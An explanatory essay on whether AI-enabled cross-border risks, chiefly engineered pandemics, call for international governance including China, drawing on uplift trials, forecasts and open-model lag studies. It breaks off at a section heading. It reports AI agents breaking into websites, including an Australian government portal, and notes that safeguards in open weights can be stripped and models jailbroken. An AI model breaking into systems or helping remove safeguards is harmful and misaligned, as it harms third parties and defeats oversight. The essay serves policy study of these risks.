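# Whether AI risks that cross borders, such as engineered pandemics, require strong international governance that includes China

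## The argument and its terms

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, standards and institutions through which states try to manage AI, which companies build in a few countries and people use in nearly every country. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or harms people on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. Many researchers and officials believe that some of these risks require strong international rules, and that such rules would fail without China.

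A simple case illustrates the argument. A man who wants to cause an outbreak questions an AI model built by a company in a second country and orders material from a firm in a third. The disease he releases spreads through all three countries and then through dozens that had no part in it. The police where he lived could have watched him, the AI company's government could have required it to refuse such questions, and the seller's government could have required the seller to check the order. No single government could have taken all three measures, and the other countries the disease reached could not have taken any of them.

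The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, played out a larger version at the Munich Security Conference. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* describes the exercise, in which a fictional extremist group uses AI tools to engineer a virus, causing a pandemic with more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. An engineered pandemic is one whose pathogen people have built or modified, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. NTI calls its scenario a plausible near-term risk, but the casualty figures are part of the script and don't measure how likely such an event is.

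### Five claims

The argument for strong governance that includes China breaks down into five claims:

1. AI makes a catastrophic attack feasible for more people.
2. No single country can contain the capability.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Separate national action therefore falls short, and strong international governance would do better.
5. Such governance needs China, and early talks between Washington and Beijing are the way to begin.

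Claim 1 is that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, because models can supply on request some of the knowledge that specialists take years to acquire. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks this as the most immediate danger. It also acknowledges that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still hinders attackers, though less than before.

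Controlled trials provide the most direct evidence on this claim. Researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how they do at the same task. The difference is the model's uplift, or how much better people do with an AI system than with other resources. Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. Suppose 10 volunteers in 100 finish a task with the internet, 15 with last year's model and 16 with this year's. The new model has an uplift of six percentage points, but it adds only one point to what people could already do. A government that looks only at uplift may want to hold the new model back, but considering marginal risk may lead it to ask what to do about the old one.

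In 2023, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate that AI might enable unskilled people to mount large biological attacks within two to three years (recounted in Patrick and Barton 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). That period has now ended. The absence of such an attack would not refute him, since he was predicting what people would be able to do, and many who could do harm never try. Patrick and Barton consider it very unlikely that an engineered pathogen could wipe out humanity, but they expect the risk of mass-casualty attacks to grow, which is enough for the argument to hold.

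Claim 2 rests largely on open-weight models. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set in training that determine its answers. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. A closed model stays on the company's computers, where staff can look for misuse, turn a customer away or withdraw the product. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one monitors them.

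How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites estimates that they trail frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that is right, a country that puts safeguards on its own closed models gains some months before a comparable model is free to download elsewhere. Researchers can test this claim by observing released models and examining evidence on what Chinese developers can build.

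Claim 3 is least controversial for disease. The Belfer Center notes that the virus that causes COVID-19 had reached nearly every country by March 2020. Outbreak history and models of disease spread can show how quickly diseases cross borders and how much closing borders slows them. Cyberattacks do their damage abroad through trade. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites two analysts, Yang and Zhang, who say that a cyberattack that shut down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic. They may well be right, but their comparison is a conjecture about supply chains, whereas the pandemic's global effects actually happened.

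Most of the dispute concerns claim 4. Establishing it requires showing that binding rules would do better than national measures and looser cooperation, not only that the danger is shared. The reasoning starts from the weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The standard example is gene synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. If nine firms screen and a tenth does not, a determined buyer goes to the tenth, whatever country it is in.

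The same gap exists within countries, however. The Belfer Center notes that US screening rules do not bind every private supplier, so a defender of national action can reply that governments should first close the gap at home. Several kinds of evidence bear on who is right. Theoretical work examines when shared harm needs joint rules. The record of past agreements shows whether states keep such rules. One of these agreements is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans these weapons but has no inspection system. Design studies examine what an international AI body could do and how it could check compliance.

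Claim 5 makes two points that people tend to treat as one. The first is that China is indispensable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects Chinese models to pose risks comparable to those of American models soon, and argues that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. The second point is about procedure, since a person could agree that China must take part and still prefer to begin at the United Nations or among allies. Chinese laws, documents and conduct help assess the first point, while the record of official talks and the judgement of experienced negotiators help assess the second.

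Diplomats sort such talks into tracks. Track 1 talks are between officials, like the US–Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks include only outside experts. R. David Edelman, who appears in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*, spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. This mixture is useful because companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments hold the power to act on it. Xiao (2026) calls this the "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

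### Three kinds of risk that may cross borders

The opening case is an example of misuse by people, in which someone who intends harm gets help from an AI system. This category includes biological attacks, as well as cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists on power grids and hospitals. Neither China nor the United States gains when a terrorist acquires an AI system that can help with such attacks. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regards misuse by non-state groups as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between the two countries.

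AI systems may also act outside their instructions without anyone intending harm. This has begun to happen on a small scale. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into websites. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* lists an Australian government portal among the targets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, so a failure in its system became a problem for the Australian government.

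The extreme form is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible. Experts disagree widely about whether this could ever happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but its evidence ends in December 2025, before the break-ins. The break-ins fall far short of loss of control, but they make it harder to treat unsupervised AI action across borders as purely hypothetical.

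Escalation between states works differently again. Xiao describes how an AI system might issue a false warning or carry out a cyber operation that no commander ordered. The other side, with little time or information to tell an accident from an attack, could assume it was deliberate and retaliate. Distrust increases the danger. In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Although a government can keep people in charge of its own weapons without anyone's consent, it cannot by itself stop a rival from misreading an accident.

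The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic group includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. Those effects may be large, but the case for strong governance is about sudden catastrophes.

### Four degrees of governance

People who argue about "international governance" often mean arrangements of very different strength. Four degrees of strength cover most of the range, which the restaurants on a single street can illustrate.

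| Degree | What the parties accept | On a street of restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | They tell one another what they know | Cooks warn each other about a supplier's bad fish |
| Voluntary common standards | They follow the same practice as long as they choose to | Owners sign a hygiene code and may drop it |
| Binding rules | They take on a legal duty | The law sets a temperature for refrigerators, but no inspector calls |
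| Binding rules with inspection and penalties | They take on a legal duty, let others check it and bear the cost of a breach | An inspector arrives unannounced and can close the kitchen |

Strong international governance means binding rules, with or without inspection and penalties. Inspection adds verification, a way for one party to an agreement to check that another keeps it.

States already use all four degrees in one field or another. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have agreed, as part of their 2026 dialogue, to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. This is exchange of information. NTI's proposed international forum to share norms and standards on AI and biology would amount to voluntary common standards. The BWC is binding but has no inspections,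 while the ban on chemical weapons includes them, and China has admitted hundreds on its territory, according to The Diplomat (2024). Beijing therefore has no objection in principle to foreign inspectors, at least for chemicals. It is much less clear whether it would admit them to its AI laboratories and what they could check there.

Parallel action requires none of these binding commitments. Each side adopts a safety measure for its own reasons and tells the other, without exchanging concessions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives an example from 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

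### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Several writers support the argument, though many do not endorse it in full. Patrick and Barton, who write for the Carnegie Endowment, ask for the most. They want better verification under the BWC and penalties for states that break their obligations. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks to produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities too. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, reasons that the biological dangers of freely available models threaten all states, but he proposes only shared norms. Xiao makes the Chinese case for cooperation and proposes contact points, working groups and protected meetings of scientists.

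The heads of AI laboratories have mostly supported the premise. Xiao quotes Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, on the need for "urgent action" against the risks of more general AI, and she finds similar concern in Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, both Chinese developers. None of the three calls for a treaty in the statements she presents. Daily Sabah reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk".

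The opponents reject different claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* withholds judgement on claim 1, that AI puts an attack within more people's reach, because nobody yet knows how far material obstacles still stop an attacker. Bessent implicitly disputes claim 2, that no country can contain the capability, when he calls an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

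Claim 4, that strong international governance would work better than countries acting separately, has the most opponents. Trump rejects it outright and opposes "any form of globalist regulation". MacCarthy and Schonander welcome talks with China but do not want them to aim at a binding treaty. The Belfer Center would establish American safeguards first, then extend them through treaties. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term and would start with information sharing.

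The objection to claim 5 is that China would make a poor partner. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was trustworthy and expected talks to lead to theft of intellectual property. Other critics, whose case Kimmel describes and then answers, think Beijing would concede very little and use long negotiations to delay any change.

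## Controlled trials of AI help with dangerous biology

The first of the five claims, that AI puts a catastrophic attack within more people's reach, is the easiest to test by experiment. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers set them harmless tasks that require similar skills.

The models in these trials are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they do well on written tests of biology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61% without human help. These scores don't show whether an untrained person could use a model's knowledge in a laboratory. The largest attempt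 to find out took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for Active Site, a research non-profit. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so most knew some science despite having little lab experience.

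The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

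The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three, because failing any one would leave a person without a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

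Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
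| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for human cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people get further through the tasks without helping more of them finish.

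Nine completions is a very small number to draw conclusions from. If two of the five people who succeeded in the internet group had spoiled their last samples, and two more people in the model group had succeeded, the model group would have led six to three. The models would then have appeared to double the success rate.

The model group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a model that cuts success to about a quarter roughly as well as one that multiplies it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a trial of this size could reliably detect that difference. At the internet group's observed success rate, however, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the model truly doubled the odds of success.

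Because of this weakness, the researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance. Together, the results do not rule out a doubling of the success rate, but they make a fivefold gain unlikely, at least for these models and participants.

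The conditions were easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which spared participants much of what an attacker would have to arrange. But they also barred all participants from asking other people for help and stopped after eight weeks, limits an attacker would not face.

### Written tests of the same kind of user

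*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer. It came out in the same month as the Active Site trial and used models of the same generation, but the result was very different.

The trial had 57 participants and eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having access to AI models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, each under only one condition.

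Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, so it is larger than the increase in accuracy itself. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is more than three times as high.

Even so, the novices outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. They scored 28% against the experts' 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41% against 31% on a test about human pathogens. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33% against 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample, so some of the novices' advantage may come from having more time.

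Models made no measurable difference on one set, a long virology design task, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Everyone in that task received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If they are right, much of the help models give is in finding and explaining published work. This result is less reliable than the others because the task's instructions contained an error.

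The models in this study kept their safeguards, but 90% of participants with access to the models gave no sign, in what they wrote about their work, of difficulty getting around those safeguards. This figure doesn't show how the models would respond to someone who openly asked for a weapon.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Part of the explanation is hand skill. A novice can read about unhealthy cells without being able to recognize them. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching others.

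Scoring also affects the results, because a written test gives credit for each question separately, whereas the laboratory measure required success at every stage. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three only about 6% of the time. Experts also usually write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a bad answer.

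How people used the models probably affected the results. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Between weeks two and eight, the group with models came to think them less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. But participants who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive.

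The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts. They found frequent incorrect advice, including the wrong pieces of DNA for the assembly task, and concluded that lack of manual skill was not the only barrier.

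How long the trial's result will hold depends partly on why the novices failed. Better models would change little if most failures came from poor manual skill, but each improvement would remove some of the obstacle if many came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 gave correct advice where the mid-2025 models had erred. This improvement is a reason to repeat the trial, but it can't replace a new one because they measured only the advice, not what novices could do with it.

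Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on their own years of laboratory work, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The low success rates in the Active Site trial are evidence against the strongest version of their argument, because most participants failed even supposedly foundational tasks despite having eight weeks, a free laboratory and the offer of a completion bonus. But keeping cells alive proved easier than the experts had expected, with or without a model.

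### Help for people who already have training

By mid-2026, about ten public studies had compared people with and without an AI model on biological tasks. Most asked for written answers or plans. Hong and colleagues point out that the few earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. In one of these, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had never done such work, the group with the model did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. Most of the studies' results suggest that AI helps somewhat, but few are statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, also calls the evidence mixed and adds that how much AI helps may depend on what the user already knows.

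Some critics think researchers are wrong to focus on novices. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so trained people should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a novice succeeds in a trial, people with some expertise may have had dangerous help for years. Past cases partly support this view. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States probably came from a senior biodefence researcher.

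The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who is also a senior author on the Active Site trial, estimates that about 150,000 people hold doctorates in laboratory biology and that a fifth of them, or 30,000, could make a virus in a laboratory. About 20 million people hold bachelor's degrees in science or technical subjects, and he estimates that 1% of them, or 200,000, could do the same. But he assumes that a capable person with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try, with a yearly chance of 0.3 in a million rather than 0.03.

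Multiplying these figures gives 0.009 expected attempts a year from people with doctorates and 0.006 from people with bachelor's degrees, before allowing for people the authorities would stop. On these assumptions, people with doctorates are the greater danger today, even though there are fewer of them.

Righetti then supposes that AI coaching raises the capable share from 1% to 11% among bachelor's graduates and from 20% to 40% among people with doctorates, and makes bachelor's graduates twice as likely to try. Expected attempts rise to 0.018 from people with doctorates and 0.132 from bachelor's graduates, which makes the bachelor's graduates about seven times as dangerous as a group. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right at different times. Trained people would gain first, and the much larger number of partly trained people would matter more once models became good teachers.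 The inputs are rough judgements, and the result depends heavily on how willing each group is to try.

Trials have so far tested trained people only on written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on planning tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The difference was clearer in Anthropic's 2026 trials, where biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the company's models and 0.37 with the internet alone.

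*Section 2*, a summary of the tests that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a written virology exercise. People who used this model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete and correct plan. People who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used Opus 4.6, so chance or differences between participants probably account for some of the variation.

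No published trial had tested trained people in a laboratory by mid-2026. In an account published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, one of the Active Site organisers explained why such trials are difficult. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The trials would also need closer oversight because the participants could do more harm with what they learned.

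### Newer models and what their developers report

Nobody appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with models from 2026. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running, which helps to explain the delay. The trial's organiser proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. The proposal covers only models whose release a company can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

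For recent models, the main evidence is what developers say about their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review by MCNAIR, describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

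Anthropic has treated several of its 2026 models as having crossed the lower threshold. In July, for example, it classed Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Taken at face value, this goes well beyond what Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory, but treating a model as dangerous is partly a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, which is a weaker claim than having shown that the models do.

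Anthropic is less certain about the higher threshold, CB-2. In *Claude Fable 5*, published in June 2026, it judged that its most capable models had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's reviewers, looking at the later Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run more trials with people and to let outsiders assess the risk independently. As far as they knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was from May.

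OpenAI has been testing how much of the work a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which a GPT-6.2 model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In another, models predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. These exercises are useful tests of capability, but they do not measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person do the work.

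The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. The company had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The survey listed no trial for the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, so a government that wanted to know how much Chinese models help an attacker would have had no comparable trial from either company to consult.

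### From trial results to a yearly probability

A trial measures success at a task, but governments want to know how likely an epidemic is. That also depends on things no laboratory can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people with a motive for mass murder rarely have the skill and resources for a biological attack. AI might increase the number of people with all three, but there have been so few attacks that there is little data for calculating by how much. Researchers therefore ask for estimates from experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

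In the largest study of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain levels of ability. The median specialist estimate was 0.3% without any such assumption and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A constant yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

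Most of the panel had expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A later survey gives reason to doubt that the real risk is now 1.5%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before its results were known. They also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, although models had by then passed the virology test. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters may react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to one that has happened.

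The trial's results surprised the forecasters. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If 25% of people in a future trial succeeded with models and only 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

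Righetti reached his own estimate by multiplying together estimates for each step from capable person to epidemic. He considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and assumed that one attack in five would spread widely. He starts with a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. This rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning the attack. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

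| Estimate | Assumption | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | No added assumption | 0.3% |
| | AI matches top virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with two safeguards in force | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | After the Active Site result | 0.2% |
| | A future trial finds a fivefold gain | 0.7% |
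| Righetti | Without further AI help | 0.15% |
| | AI coaches both laboratory work and planning | 1.0% |

The Active Site trial does not settle whether models have reached Righetti's threshold of a ten-percentage-point gain. With the internet group's 6.6% success rate as the base, the top of the confidence interval implies a rate of about 17% with models, a gain of just over ten points. The best estimate, however, is no gain. The virus in the trial was also simpler to make than influenza, so even a ten-point gain would not have met his test.

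Forecasters disagree widely around all these medians. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Forecasters have also erred in both directions, underestimating how models would do on written tests and overestimating how novices would do in the laboratory. Still, across three separate exercises, the typical estimate of the present risk is a few tenths of a percent a year or less, and it rises severalfold if AI starts to give many people real laboratory ability.

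The specialists in the 2025 study thought that safeguards could remove most of that rise. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They then assumed that frontier models stayed closed and resisted "jailbreaking", the use of tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and that all the major economies made gene synthesis screening compulsory. With these measures, the median fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is a judgement about measures working as intended across the major economies, so it can't be used to estimate what one country could achieve alone.

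## Observations of released models and of incidents across borders

Claim 2 is that no single country can contain the capability. Most of the evidence on it comes from models that companies have already released. One government's attempt to restrict a model and several break-ins by AI agents are also relevant.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because its computers could not keep up with demand (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot could turn people away while K3 ran only on its own service. But by the end of July it had published the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and anyone with enough computing power could run the model without Moonshot's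 permission.

Everyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete working copy. If the developer deletes the original, the copies still work, and their owners can pass them on. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Most of a developer's safeguards stop working when people run a model from its released weights on their own computers. Monitoring, account closures and classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers) work only when requests pass through the developer's computers. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

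A government can punish a company for publishing a model, or a resident for misusing one, but punishment does not retrieve copies from other countries. Governments and developers therefore have the most influence before release. For example, if a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, and users would have to train the model on that material themselves.

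Moonshot says it did this for hacking in a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified these figures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the measure slowed the increase in capability but did not stop it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards of this kind.

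### How far open models trail closed ones

The permanence of open models would matter much less if they were many years behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many test results to compare the best open models with earlier closed ones. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Any estimate of the lag in months is approximate, because the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159 and the average gap between open and closed models is only eight points.

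AISI tested only hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. It estimated that one of these networks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 20-hour network it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it.

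The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of a closed model from December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives further estimates using outside data, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives one for GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
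|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, earlier report | General | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, models from 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but the October figure does not show that it is still narrowing. AISI had warned that open models might not match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The general figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's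 four months would give eight months, still less than a year.

None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its own to other fields. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American start-up Reflection AI gave 13 open models the 107 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, while human experts scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2's score is close to what the latest models achieved in spring 2026 on a longer version of the test. The versions differ too much to calculate a lag, but the best open models seem to have reached roughly the same level by the autumn.

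A short lag between closed and open models limits what one country's safeguards can achieve. Suppose AI becomes capable enough that the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.25%. If one country makes its closed models perfectly safe but an equally capable open model appears six months later, the safeguards prevent half a year of added risk, or about half a percentage point. That is about a twentieth of the risk added over ten years. The safeguards would prevent more if attackers were slow to switch or found the open model hard to run, and each more capable generation of models would bring a new delay.

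AISI sees the delay as time for defenders to prepare. In computer security, a few months is enough to repair many weaknesses. Improving disease surveillance or persuading every DNA supplier to screen its orders would probably take longer. Bessent's preferred defence, an American technological lead, also gives defenders time, but it doesn't keep the capability within the United States unless the lead grows much longer than these measurements suggest.

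### How open models answer dangerous biological questions

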